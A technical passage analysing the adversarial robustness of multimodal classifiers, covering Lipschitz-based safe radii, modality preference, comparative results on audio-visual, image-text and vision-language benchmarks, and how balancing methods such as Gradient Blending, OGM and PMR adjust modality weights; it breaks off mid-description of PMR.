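Yang and colleagues call the product $\eta^{(m)} = c^{(m)}\tau^{(m)}$ the *vulnerability indicator* of modality $m$. The single-modality radii share a numerator, so the modality with the larger indicator has the smaller guaranteed radius. The indicator also avoids the integration factor's scaling problem. If larger features and smaller classifier weights shrink $c$, $\tau$ grows in proportion and $\eta$ stays the same.

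Earlier work applied the same reasoning to models with one input. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary from the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, calls the difference in scores the *class margin* and the distance the *input margin*. The lead $D$ is a class margin, and the safe radius is a lower bound on the input margin. The multimodal version splits the Lipschitz constant into one part per modality so they can be compared.

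### A worked example

Suppose the integration factors are 2 and 1, the Lipschitz constants 3 and 1, and the margins 1.0 and 0.5, with no bias term. The lead is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the vulnerability indicators are 6 and 1.

| Attack | Calculation | Guaranteed safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| Both modalities, one shared length | 2.5 / √(6² + 1²) | 0.41 |
| Modality 1 alone | 2.5 / 6 | 0.42 |
| Modality 2 alone | 2.5 / 1 | 2.5 |

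If the bounds are exact, an attacker who can reach only modality 1 needs a perturbation just 1.4% longer than one who can reach both. The best joint attack is almost entirely an attack on modality 1, with a perturbation of length 0.405 there and 0.068 in modality 2. An attacker who can reach only modality 2 needs a perturbation six times as long as one who can reach only modality 1.

The advantage of the joint attack depends on the ratio of the indicators. An attack on one modality alone needs a perturbation 41% longer than the joint attack when the indicators are equal, and 12% longer when their ratio is 2 to 1. For two modalities under a shared budget, 41% is the largest increase the formula allows, so even a well-balanced model gains only limited protection when the attacker can change just one input.

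A joint attacker gains more when each modality has its own budget. The inequality before the Cauchy–Schwarz step shows that the prediction is then safe as long as $\eta^{(1)}\epsilon_1 + \eta^{(2)}\epsilon_2$ stays below the lead. In the example, a joint attacker with equal budgets needs 2.5/7 = 0.36 per modality, compared with 0.42 for an attack on modality 1 alone. The difference can be much larger in practice, as it was in Tian and Xu's FGSM results.

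The example also shows why an attacked input can do more damage than a missing one. If modality 1 contributed nothing, modality 2 would still give the true class a lead of 0.5. The attack moves modality 1's margin from 1.0 to −0.25, so modality 1 now contributes enough toward the rival class to cancel that lead.

### What preference does to the radius

Without a bias term, the radius for an attack on modality 1 splits into two parts:

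$$\frac{D(x)}{c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}} = \frac{\zeta^{(1)}}{\tau^{(1)}} + \frac{c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}}{c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}}$$

The first part is the radius modality 1 would have if the model used only that modality. The second is the protection the clean modality adds. In the example, these are 0.33 and 0.08, so most of the protection comes from the modality under attack.

Yang and colleagues attribute two harms to modality preference, and both reduce the second part. The first is a small margin in the neglected modality, whose encoder stops learning early. In the example, raising that margin from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the lead from 2.5 to 3.5 and all three radii by 40%, so modality 1 is better protected even though modality 1 itself is unchanged.

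That calculation holds the Lipschitz constants fixed, but further training may change them. If the better-trained second encoder also becomes more sensitive, with its constant rising from 1 to 4, the radius for modality 1 still grows to 0.58, but the radius for modality 2 falls from 2.5 to 0.88. The worst case improves, and the gap between the two radii narrows.

The second harm is a large integration factor on the preferred modality, which multiplies any change that an attacker makes to its margin. Doubling $c^{(1)}$ in the example halves the protection from modality 2, from 0.08 to 0.04. Training on clean data favors modalities that separate the classes, regardless of how sensitive their margins are to small changes, so a model can come to prefer a modality with a large $\tau$. Its indicator then dominates the others, and the joint radius is approximately $D/\eta^{(1)}$, the radius for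 attacking that modality alone. The integration factor also appears in the lead, so reducing it shrinks the lead too.

The argument therefore also requires the preferred modality to have a small ratio $\zeta/\tau$, meaning that an attacker can change its margin with a small perturbation. A modality with a large factor and a large ratio would be preferred but hard to attack.

Shang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing*, describe a similar failure in recommender systems, which rank items for a user instead of assigning classes. The score margin between items that suit the user and items that do not drops sharply in the sensitive modality, and the other modalities do not make up for the loss.

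### The measured gap on Kinetics-Sounds

Yang and colleagues tested the explanation on a version of Kinetics-Sounds with 31 classes and about 22,000 clips. They took three frames from each video and used late fusion with a ResNet18 encoder for each modality. The single-modality attacks had an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0. The jointly trained baseline gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Video attacked | Audio attacked |
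|---|---|---|
| None (clean clips) | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| FGM, one gradient step | 61.6% | 14.3% |
| PGD, many steps | 61.6% | 11.0% |

The video attack lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and the audio attack, which targets this model's preferred modality, lowers it by 53.3. Worst single-modality accuracy is 11.0%. Any-modality accuracy must lie between 8.3% and 11.0%, because the model gets so few clips right under the audio attack that the video attack can add few errors.

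One gradient step does nearly as much damage as the full search, which suggests that the audio margin falls steadily along the gradient direction over this distance. Adversarial training on both modalities narrows the gap but doesn't close it, with accuracy at 63.2% under the video attack and 36.9% under the audio attack. The paper reports that accuracy is also lower under the audio attack for two other robust training methods.

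The indicators are consistent with this. The paper presents them as heat maps, with a cell for each pair of classes, and concludes that audio is clearly the more vulnerable modality in the jointly trained model. Another plot shows the share of clips that are safe from single-modality perturbations of each size. The paper also uses t-SNE plots, which arrange feature vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, as evidence that the video encoder is under-trained. The classes separate better in the audio features than in the video features. These plots are weak evidence about margins, because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances.

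This evidence does not isolate preference as the cause. The heat maps combine the factor and the Lipschitz constant, so audio could have the larger indicator because the classifier relies on it heavily, because the audio encoder is unusually sensitive, or both. Reporting the two separately would not resolve this, because rescaling the features increases one and decreases the other. Two quantities that rescaling does not change would be more informative. The contribution $c\zeta$ measures how much the classifier relies on a modality when the data are clean, and the ratio $\zeta/\tau$ measures how hard that modality would be to attack alone. If audio had the larger contribution and the lower ratio, that would directly support the paper's account.

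Both accuracies are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. That is enough to establish the weakness to audio attacks, but a better search for attacks might lower the 61.6% under video attack.

### Loose bounds and the order of attack

The safe radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the true distance may be much larger. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a model can be hard to fool with no way to prove it. They also note that every standard feed-forward network has some Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. The quick estimate multiplies the constants of the separate layers and is usually far too large.

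Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can overestimate the constant of the whole network. Suppose one linear layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 10 and the product is 100. A radius based on the product would be one hundredth of the radius based on the true constant.

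If the guaranteed radii were equally loose for all modalities, they would still rank the modalities correctly, but nothing ensures this. In the worked example, the guaranteed radii are 0.42 for modality 1 and 2.5 for modality 2, but the true distances could be 4 and 2.6, in which case the attacker should choose modality 2. This could happen if the first encoder is very sensitive to a few unusual inputs but stable around the clip in question. The formula therefore explains why an attack on a modality with a large indicator may succeed, but the attack has to be run to confirm that it does.

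Tighter constants take a lot of computation because each pair of classes has its own margin, and 31 classes make 465 pairs for each modality. Yang and colleagues describe this calculation as computationally demanding, which is one reason their training method uses a different classifier. Estimating the constants from slopes at a sample of points can miss the steepest slope, and the resulting radius may then be too long to be guaranteed.

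*SAGG* (2026) avoids the pairwise calculation. For independent encoders and a linear classifier, it multiplies each encoder's constant $\ell^{(m)}$ by $\|W^{(m)}\|_{\mathrm{op}}$, the largest factor by which that modality's block of classifier weights can lengthen a vector. If only modality $m$ changes, the safe radius is the lead over the closest rival divided by twice this product. This radius is never more than 71% of the pairwise one, because $\|W_y^{(m)}-W_j^{(m)}\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|W^{(m)}\|_{\mathrm{op}}$.

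### Other fusion designs

The split into one indicator per modality requires that an attack on the audio does not change the video features. This holds in late fusion with separate encoders and a linear final layer. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar bound for late fusion with a weight assigned to each modality, and also concludes that larger unimodal margins make the model more robust.

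Intermediate fusion breaks the separation because each modality's features depend on both inputs. Yang and colleagues extend the bound by giving each margin a Lipschitz constant for each input. If $\tau^{(mn)}$ limits the effect of input $n$ on the margin of modality $m$, the indicator of input 2 becomes

$$\eta^{(2)} = c^{(1)}\tau^{(12)} + c^{(2)}\tau^{(22)}$$

The first term matters most when the model strongly prefers modality 1. In the worked example, if the second input also affects the first modality's margin, with a constant of 1, the indicator of input 2 rises from 1 to 3 and its safe radius falls from 2.5 to 0.83. An attack on the neglected input can now act through the preferred modality's features and benefit from their large integration factor. Exchanging information between streams may thus give the attacker a second route, so the low weight on the neglected input's own features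 no longer makes that input a poor target.

The same pattern can appear where the bound does not apply. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on VGGSound, and they acknowledge that it falls outside their assumptions because sound and image influence every token. Its accuracy was 43.1% with PGD on the video and 22.8% with PGD on the audio. This result supports the general observation that one input is more vulnerable, but it cannot test the bound.

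### Equal budgets and equal effort

The comparison between modalities also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose we multiply the first input in the worked example by ten and adjust the encoder to match. The model's predictions don't change, but $\tau^{(1)}$ falls from 3 to 0.3 and the safe radius of modality 1 rises from 0.42 to 4.2. Modality 2, with its radius of 2.5, now appears to be the weak point. A fair comparison would multiply each indicator by a realistic attacker's budget for that modality and compare the values of $\eta^{(m)}\epsilon_m$.

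An $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 also allows a smaller average change to each number when the input is larger. The average is about 0.01 over 10,000 numbers and about 0.0015 over the roughly 450,000 numbers in three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Image encoders like ResNet18 usually receive audio as a *spectrogram*, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. The same numerical change may be much more noticeable in a spectrogram than in video frames, or much less, and a changed spectrogram has to be converted into sound before anyone can play it. The gap between 61.6% and 11.0% was measured at equal numerical budgets, so it might shrink or grow if the attacks took equal effort.

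Other threat models do not use the $\ell_2$ radius. *MMCert* (2024) reports that certified defences designed for a single input do worse when extended to attacks on all modalities, and it sets a separate limit for each modality. In its emotion-recognition test, the attacker may change a set number of the 108 image frames and a set number of the 79,380 audio frames in each 3.6-second clip. Equal counts would be a poor comparison because one image frame covers about 33 milliseconds and one audio frame about 0.05 milliseconds. The attacker may change the chosen frames by any amount, so a radius that limits the size of the change gives no protection.

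*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio-only attacks on models that take sound, video and language, argues that altered audio is harder to detect than altered images and easier to deploy, through compromised microphones, nearby loudspeakers or transmission channels. If so, comparing attacks on audio and images at the same numerical budget may understate the danger to a model whose preferred modality is audio.

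Zhang and colleagues scaled the budget of each feature-space attack to the features and still found large differences between modalities in how much accuracy the model lost, so units don't explain the whole gap. They estimate a modality's vulnerability from the size of its features and the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. This estimate uses the slope at the clip, where a gradient attack begins, so it avoids the worst-case constants that make the safe radius loose. Unlike the safe radius, it gives no guarantee, because the slope may be much steeper a short distance away.

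## Is the preferred modality always the easiest to attack?

Under the safe-radius formula, the preferred modality is the easiest to attack only when it is also sensitive to small changes, and training does not guarantee this. In some experiments, the preferred modality is also sensitive. In others, the model seems to rely most on one input but perform worst when an attacker changes a different one.

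This can happen because removing an input and attacking it act on different quantities. In a late-fusion model, removing modality $m$ takes away its whole contribution to the lead of the true class, $c^{(m)}\zeta^{(m)}$, while an attack lowers the lead by at most the vulnerability indicator times the budget, $\eta^{(m)}\epsilon_m$. One modality can therefore matter most under removal and another under attack. Suppose a caption supplies 4 points of a lead of 5 and a picture supplies 1, their indicators are 2 and 8, each budget is 0.5, and the bounds are exact:

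| Input | Contribution to the lead | Lead after removing it | Lead after attacking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Picture | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The model prefers the caption, but the picture is easier to attack. At a budget of 0.7, attacking the picture reverses the decision, while attacking the caption leaves the original decision ahead by 3.6.

To check whether a model's preferred input is also the easiest to attack, researchers have to remove each input in turn and, separately, attack each input in turn. Yang and colleagues did both on Kinetics-Sounds, and audio mattered most in both tests. Most other studies ran only one of the tests, so they show either which input the model prefers or which is easiest to attack.

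### Three studies of Kinetics-Sounds

Two other groups worked with the same dataset and found that video mattered more than audio. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with VGG and AlexNet encoders, two older image networks, and added the encoders' outputs instead of joining them end to end. They masked a random share of each clip, up to 30% of its length, in the video, the audio or both. When the shares were equal, masking the video lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points more than masking the audio did, and they conclude that the model relies heavily on visual input.

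Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, ran PGD on each modality separately. Their fused model's accuracy was 86.5% on clean clips and 6.6% when they attacked only the video. Attacking only the audio lowered accuracy to 85.6%, a loss of about 14 of the 1,504 test clips. A joint attack lowered it to 5.0%, so an attacker who already controlled the video gained little by also attacking the audio.

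| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video encoder | ResNet18 on three frames | R(2+1)D network and transformer | VGG |
| Audio encoder | ResNet18 | Convolution with self-attention | AlexNet |
| Fusion | Concatenation | Concatenation | Sum |
| Test | PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 1.0; removal | PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 0.1 | Random masking of up to 30% |
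| Clean accuracy | 64.3% | 86.5% | Not comparable |
| Video perturbed | 61.6% under attack | 6.6% under attack | 12.3 points worse than audio |
| Audio perturbed | 11.0% under attack | 85.6% under attack | Smaller loss |

The three results conflict less directly than they appear to. Random masking is not an attack, so the 12.3 points concern only preference, on which Zhang, Liang and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues. Li and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues about which input is easier to attack. They describe video as the dominant source for this task but did not remove either input. None of the three studies shows a model that prefers one input and is easier to attack through the other. They do show that neither preference nor vulnerability is a property of the dataset, since models trained on much the same clips differ in both.

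### What could explain the reversal

The video encoder is the most likely cause. Yang and colleagues gave a ResNet18 only the first, middle and last frame of each clip, which leaves out most of the movement. The R(2+1)D network that Li and colleagues used also captures motion, which should help with classes that are human actions. Li and colleagues' clean accuracy is 22 points higher, and they left out audio-only results on this dataset because audio alone performed poorly. A model that gets most of its evidence from a strong video encoder is unlikely to depend much on the sound.

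Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the choice of encoder can change how strongly a model prefers one modality. With ResNet18 for both inputs, removing the audio lowered accuracy by 41 points and removing the video lowered it by 16. Larger ResNet34 encoders gave almost the same split. When a transformer processed the audio, clean accuracy fell to 55.4%, and the losses were 28 points for audio and 22 for video. The model still preferred audio, but changing one encoder had closed most of the gap. They ran only joint attacks on these variants, so it is unclear whether each modality's vulnerability changed along with the preference.

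The tenfold difference in attack budgets cannot easily explain the video results, because Li and colleagues used the smaller budget and caused a much larger loss, 79.9 points compared with 2.7. Input scaling may account for some of the gap.

The audio attack on Kinetics-Sounds more plausibly failed because the fused model hardly used the audio features than because the attack budget was too small. Li and colleagues used the same budget on AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound events, where the attack cut an audio-only model's mean average precision, a score for how well it ranks the correct labels, from 0.383 to 0.183. A budget that does this much harm to one audio model is probably large enough to disturb the audio features on Kinetics-Sounds too.

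The masking result needs a different explanation, because masking part of a clip tests how redundant each input is as well as how much the model relies on it. The sound of a power tool changes little over ten seconds, so losing a fifth of it removes little information, but the decisive moment of an action may be visible only once. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing each input completely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also found that masking the same moments in both streams hurt more than masking different moments, which suggests that one stream can make up for a gap in the other.

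That study is inconsistent about which encoder it used for each input. The paper assigns VGG to video and AlexNet to audio in the masking experiment, but its later description of the models swaps the two. VGG is the deeper network, so whether the preferred input also had the stronger encoder depends on which assignment is correct.

Pretraining could also matter, since video is easier to learn from when its encoder has already been trained on millions of photographs. Yang and colleagues mention pretraining for their UCF101 networks and for an extra transformer test, but not for the ResNet18 model on Kinetics-Sounds. Li and colleagues specify neither the pretraining nor the number of frames in their setup section. The three groups also used different versions of the dataset, with 31, 34 and 27 classes. Chance may also contribute, as in the proof by Huang and colleagues. A test that changed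 only the video encoder, repeated over several runs, would separate these explanations.

Tian and Xu's experiments on the same dataset also suggest that the weak input can't be reliably guessed from the data. Audio was much less informative than the other input, yet attacking audio alone was enough to defeat their fused model.

### A near tie on AudioSet

On AudioSet, where the labels describe sounds, audio should be the more useful input. Li and colleagues' fused model had a mean average precision of 0.427 on clean clips, 0.310 with the audio under attack and 0.339 with the video under attack. They describe the two modalities as about equally robust. Attacking audio lowered precision slightly more, but the difference is small given that the task favours audio.

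The joint attack reduced the score by 0.245, to 0.182. The two separate losses add up to only 0.205, so each modality partly made up for damage to the other. Fusion also protected the model when only the audio was attacked. The fused model scored 0.310, compared with 0.183 for the audio-only model, but attacking both inputs removed that advantage.

Robustness also varied between classes. Li and colleagues found that simple sounds such as sirens, bells and crying children withstood attacks better than complex ones such as traffic. The ranking of the modalities for a whole dataset can therefore be reversed in some classes.

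### Tasks that depend on text

Yang and colleagues ran one image-text test, on Food101, which pairs photographs of dishes with written descriptions. A Vision Transformer encoded the image, BERT, a pretrained language network, encoded the text, and a classifier received both sets of features. The results for ordinary joint training were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 82.2% |
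| Text removed | 5.0% |
| Image removed | 78.3% |
| PGD on the image | 72.8% |

The preference for text is very strong, yet attacking the image lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, more than twice the 3.9 points lost by removing it. The audio on Kinetics-Sounds showed the same pattern. The text limits the damage, and nearly nine tenths of the correct answers remain correct under attack.

This test cannot identify the weaker input because Yang and colleagues did not attack the text. FGM and PGD make small changes to continuous values, but words are discrete. An attacker who could rewrite the whole description might reduce accuracy to 5% or below, while one who could replace only a single word might lower it by less than the image attack did. So whether the preferred input is also the weakest depends on how many words the attacker can change.

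Sentiment analysis offers a clearer case of a mismatch. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues developed VARMAT, an adversarial training method that regularises the more vulnerable modalities. They first attacked each input of an undefended model on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of video, audio and text from people expressing opinions. Using PGD on the encoded features at a range of strengths, they found that video was the most vulnerable modality.

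Other work on the same dataset finds that text carries most of the information. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning via Uni-Modal Coding and Cross-Modal Prediction* (2022), a model with text, audio and video reached 85.9% on one version of binary (positive or negative) accuracy. The score was 85.5% without video, 85.3% with text alone, and 62.9% with only audio and video. *Knowledge-Guided Dynamic Modality Attention Fusion Framework for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which binary accuracy fell by about 30% without text. *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026) also found language the most informative input, using a model trained to cope with missing modalities.

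HighMMT, the transformer that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked, probably also relied on text, in which case its most vulnerable input was one that it hardly needed. This is unproven, because they did not measure which modality it preferred, and the evidence of reliance on text comes from other networks. HighMMT may have made less use of the text than the 2022 model, since its clean accuracy was noticeably lower, at 77.9%.

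Two mechanisms could make a minor input so vulnerable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues scaled each budget to the features, so a modality with larger features receives a larger absolute perturbation even if those features carry little information about sentiment. A transformer may also mix the streams before the final decision, as in intermediate fusion, so the attack on the video may act through the text features. Repeating the attack at several relative budgets and removing each input from the same network would help distinguish these explanations.

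### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and generate a written answer. Researchers usually study which input these models prefer by giving them contradictory evidence, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that describes it as grey. Unlike removing an input, this method measures which source the model follows, and neither answer has to be correct.

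Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, built 2,000 such conflicts and tested 20 open models on them. They first confirmed that every model scored above 95% when answering from either source alone, so a preference could not simply reflect an inability to read one input. They then computed how often each model sided with the image, leaving out unclear answers and those that changed when the options swapped places.

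Most models preferred the text. LLaVA1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4% of conflicts. The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families leaned towards the image, though sometimes only slightly (56.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and larger models in each family followed it more often. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) notes that under a fixed prompt template, apparent reliance on text may partly reflect where the evidence appears in the prompt. Swapping the answer options does not control for the order of the image and the passage.

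Preference also changes with input quality. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested four models while blurring images and replacing random words in passages, separately and together. The models shifted gradually towards whichever source remained more reliable. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, followed the image on clean scanned documents but switched to the text under mild blur. *Which Source Wins?* (2026), which also makes images and text progressively harder to read, finds that reliance depends on the task.

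Barua and colleagues describe the choice with a short formula:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity before the model receives either source. $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far each source alone shifts the log-odds, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them when it has both. Suppose $e_T = 4$, $e_V = -2$, $\beta_T = 0.8$, $\beta_V = 1.2$ and $\pi_0 = 0$. Then $s = 3.2 - 2.4 = 0.8$, so the model follows the text even though it gives more weight to the image.

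The formula was fitted on inputs with at most one source degraded. When both were degraded, it explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. The formula's split resembles that between unimodal margin and integration factor. However, the formula describes how models respond to ordinary blur and noise, and a worst-case perturbation can reverse the sign of $e_V$ instead of shrinking it.

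The measured drop in accuracy from image attacks varies widely. *REVAL* (2025) used PGD against the image encoder and found a 41.1% drop for InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B. Models that shared its encoder design also had large drops, while some models with other encoders lost as little as 2%. Since the attack targeted one component, a small drop may mean only that the perturbation did not transfer to a different encoder. All the models in the benchmark performed well under ordinary image corruption such as blur or noise, so resistance to corruption poorly predicts resistance to attack.

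Perturbing the text can reduce accuracy more than perturbing the image, even in models that rely more on the image. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), a sentence naming the wrong species cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true-or-false questions about bird photographs from 71.49% to 28.69%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. InternVL3's accuracy fell by 20.94 points. In this benchmark, such sentences were substantially more effective than perturbations of the visual features.

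These two families followed the image most often in the conflict tests, which suggests that a model's preferred input need not be the one whose perturbation reduces its performance most. The evidence is weak, though, because a false sentence adds new information while a bounded image perturbation is meant to leave the content unchanged, and nobody has matched the two in size. A 56.3% preference for the image also means that the text is followed in about 44% of conflicts, so a large loss from a misleading sentence is not surprising.

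Zhang, Ma and colleagues also found that an instruction in the prompt can shift which modality a model prefers. The instruction does not change the model's weights, so the image encoder stays as sensitive to an attack as before, but the encoder's output may have more or less influence on the answer. An attacker's best target could therefore change from one prompt to the next, and a robustness test with a single prompt would miss that change.

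## Which balance would be best against an attack, and do balancing methods reach it?

Strengthening a neglected modality does not necessarily make a model harder to attack, because the neglected input may be the more sensitive one. The safe radius of Yang and colleagues can be used to work out which weights would best protect a model against a given attacker. The rules below are deduced from their bound, and Yang and colleagues do not state or test them.

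### The best weights for each attacker

We fix the margins and Lipschitz constants of two trained encoders and vary only the integration factors. We assume that both margins are positive and the classifier has no bias term. Let $r^{(m)} = \zeta^{(m)}/\tau^{(m)}$ be the radius that modality $m$ would have if the model used it alone. The contribution $c^{(m)}\zeta^{(m)}$ then equals $\eta^{(m)}r^{(m)}$, and the lead of the true class is $D = \eta^{(1)}r^{(1)} + \eta^{(2)}r^{(2)}$.

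An attacker who may change either input, but not both, does best with the larger vulnerability indicator. The worst single-modality radius is therefore

$$R_{\text{single}} = \frac{\eta^{(1)}r^{(1)} + \eta^{(2)}r^{(2)}}{\max(\eta^{(1)}, \eta^{(2)})}$$

Only the ratio of the indicators matters, because doubling both doubles the numerator and the denominator. If the larger one is fixed at 1, raising the smaller one up to 1 lengthens the lead without changing the denominator. Equal indicators are therefore the best defence, and they give a radius of $r^{(1)} + r^{(2)}$. If the attacker has a different budget for each input, the products $\eta^{(m)}\epsilon_m$ should be equal instead.

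Against a joint attack with one shared $\ell_2$ length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a different answer:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\eta^{(1)}r^{(1)} + \eta^{(2)}r^{(2)}}{\sqrt{(\eta^{(1)})^2 + (\eta^{(2)})^2}} \le \sqrt{(r^{(1)})^2 + (r^{(2)})^2}$$

The two sides are equal when each indicator is proportional to $r^{(m)}$, the modality's margin divided by its Lipschitz constant. A modality that is hard to attack on its own should have more influence.

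The best balance changes again if the attacker can perturb both inputs, with a separate budget for each. The best model then uses one modality and ignores the other. The prediction is safe while $\eta^{(1)}\epsilon_1 + \eta^{(2)}\epsilon_2$ stays below $D$. The ratio of $D$ to that sum is a weighted average of $r^{(1)}/\epsilon_1$ and $r^{(2)}/\epsilon_2$, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Tian and Xu's FGSM results fit this, since their video-only model did better than their fused one when both inputs were attacked.

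Equal contributions are not the best choice against any of these attackers. They do suit a test that removes one of two inputs, because half of the lead remains whichever input is lost.

### How the weak point can move

In the worked example, modality 1 has a factor of 2, a Lipschitz constant of 3 and a margin of 1.0, and modality 2 has a factor of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 0.5. Modality 1 contributes 2 to the lead and modality 2 contributes 0.5. Changing the factors to 1 and 2 makes both contributions equal to 1. The table shows this change and the best weights under each rule for two versions of the second encoder, with Lipschitz constants of 1 and 4. It assumes the bounds are exact.

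| Lipschitz constants | Integration factors | Radius, modality 1 alone | Radius, modality 2 alone | Radius, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 (original) | 0.42 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 2 (equal contributions) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 (equal indicators) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 and 4.5 (best for joint attack) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 and 1 (original) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
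| 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 (equal contributions) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 (equal indicators) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 3 and 4 | 32 and 9 (best for joint attack) | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.36 |

Equalizing the two modalities' contributions raises the worst single-modality radius from 0.42 to 0.67 when the second encoder is stable, but lowers it from 0.42 to 0.25 when that encoder is sensitive, and modality 2 replaces modality 1 as the weak point. The two models have identical margins and leads on this clean example, so a balancing method that uses only clean predictions would treat them the same way.

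The original weights are also nearly optimal in the second case, although modality 1 contributes four times as much as modality 2. Equal indicators would raise the worst single-modality radius only from 0.42 to 0.46 and would lower the joint radius from 0.35 to 0.32.

These rules each cover one clip and one rival class, but a real classifier uses the same weights for all clips. With 31 classes, each class's weights also enter 30 pairs, so the classifier cannot set every integration factor independently. The equal-indicator rule still works fairly well under these constraints because it doesn't depend on the size of the margins, but the rule for joint attacks gives different weights for each clip. Both rules fail when one margin is negative, because that modality then favours the rival class and its best weight on that clip is zero.

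The larger simplification is to treat the encoders as fixed, when a balancing method also changes their margins and Lipschitz constants. At the best weights, the worst single-modality radius is the sum of the two encoders' separate radii. Extra training of a neglected encoder therefore increases this radius only if it raises the encoder's margin by a larger factor than its Lipschitz constant.

### What Gradient Blending, OGM and PMR adjust

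Yang and colleagues compared three balancing methods, all of which their inventors designed to improve accuracy on clean data.

*Gradient Blending*, by Wang and colleagues, attaches an extra classifier to each encoder. For $k$ modalities the network then has $k$ single-modality losses and one fused loss, and training minimises their weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{blend}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{G_i}{O_i^2}$$

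Here $G_i$ is the improvement on held-out data during a trial period, $O_i$ is the growth in overfitting over the same period, and $Z$ makes the weights sum to 1. These weights minimise the expected square of the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio for one small training step if the losses overfit independently. To estimate the weights, the method trains a separate copy of the network on each loss for a few epochs. The offline version does this once, and the online version repeats it at intervals.

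Suppose the video loss has $G = 1$ and $O = 1$, the audio loss $G = 0.5$ and $O = 2$, and the fused loss $G = 1$ and $O = 1.5$. The weights are then 0.64, 0.08 and 0.28. Gradient Blending thus gives little weight to an input that overfits, even if the fused model neglects that input. But each encoder still has its own loss, so the audio encoder can keep learning after the video already determines the fused prediction. On Kinetics, the offline version reached 74.7% accuracy and the online version 75.8%, compared with 72.6% for a network that used only video frames.

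*On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (OGM), by Peng and colleagues, adds no classifiers and slows the leading encoder instead. It splits the fused score into an audio part and a video part, gives each half of the bias, and applies a softmax to each. Let $s_i^a$ and $s_i^v$ be the probabilities that the two parts give to the true class of clip $i$. For each batch, OGM computes

$$\rho^a = \frac{\sum_i s_i^a}{\sum_i s_i^v}, \qquad k^a = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho^a) & \text{if } \rho^a > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

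and multiplies the gradient of the audio encoder by $k^a$. The video coefficient uses the inverse ratio. If audio gives the true class an average probability of 0.6, video gives it 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the audio encoder takes steps at 24% of their usual size. The coefficient jumps at the threshold: with the same $\alpha$, it drops from 1 to about 0.54 as soon as the ratio passes 1.

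Shrinking a gradient also shrinks its random variation from batch to batch, which Peng and colleagues associate with poorer generalisation, so they add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the batch gradient. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that also drops the dominant modality's features in the forward pass, with a probability that changes during training.

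Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *PMR* that slowing the faster encoder may not be enough. On CREMA-D, they compared the gradient each encoder received from the fused prediction with the one it would have received from its own prediction. The angle between the two grew sharply during training but stayed below 90 degrees. Enlarging the slower encoder's gradient helped only a little, which they attribute to that gradient pointing partly in the wrong direction.

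Their method, *Prototypical Modal Rebalance* (PMR), gives the slower encoder a loss that the other modality cannot influence. It averages each encoder's features over the training clips of a class to get that class's *prototype* $c_k$, and it classifies a clip by its distance $d$ to the prototypes:

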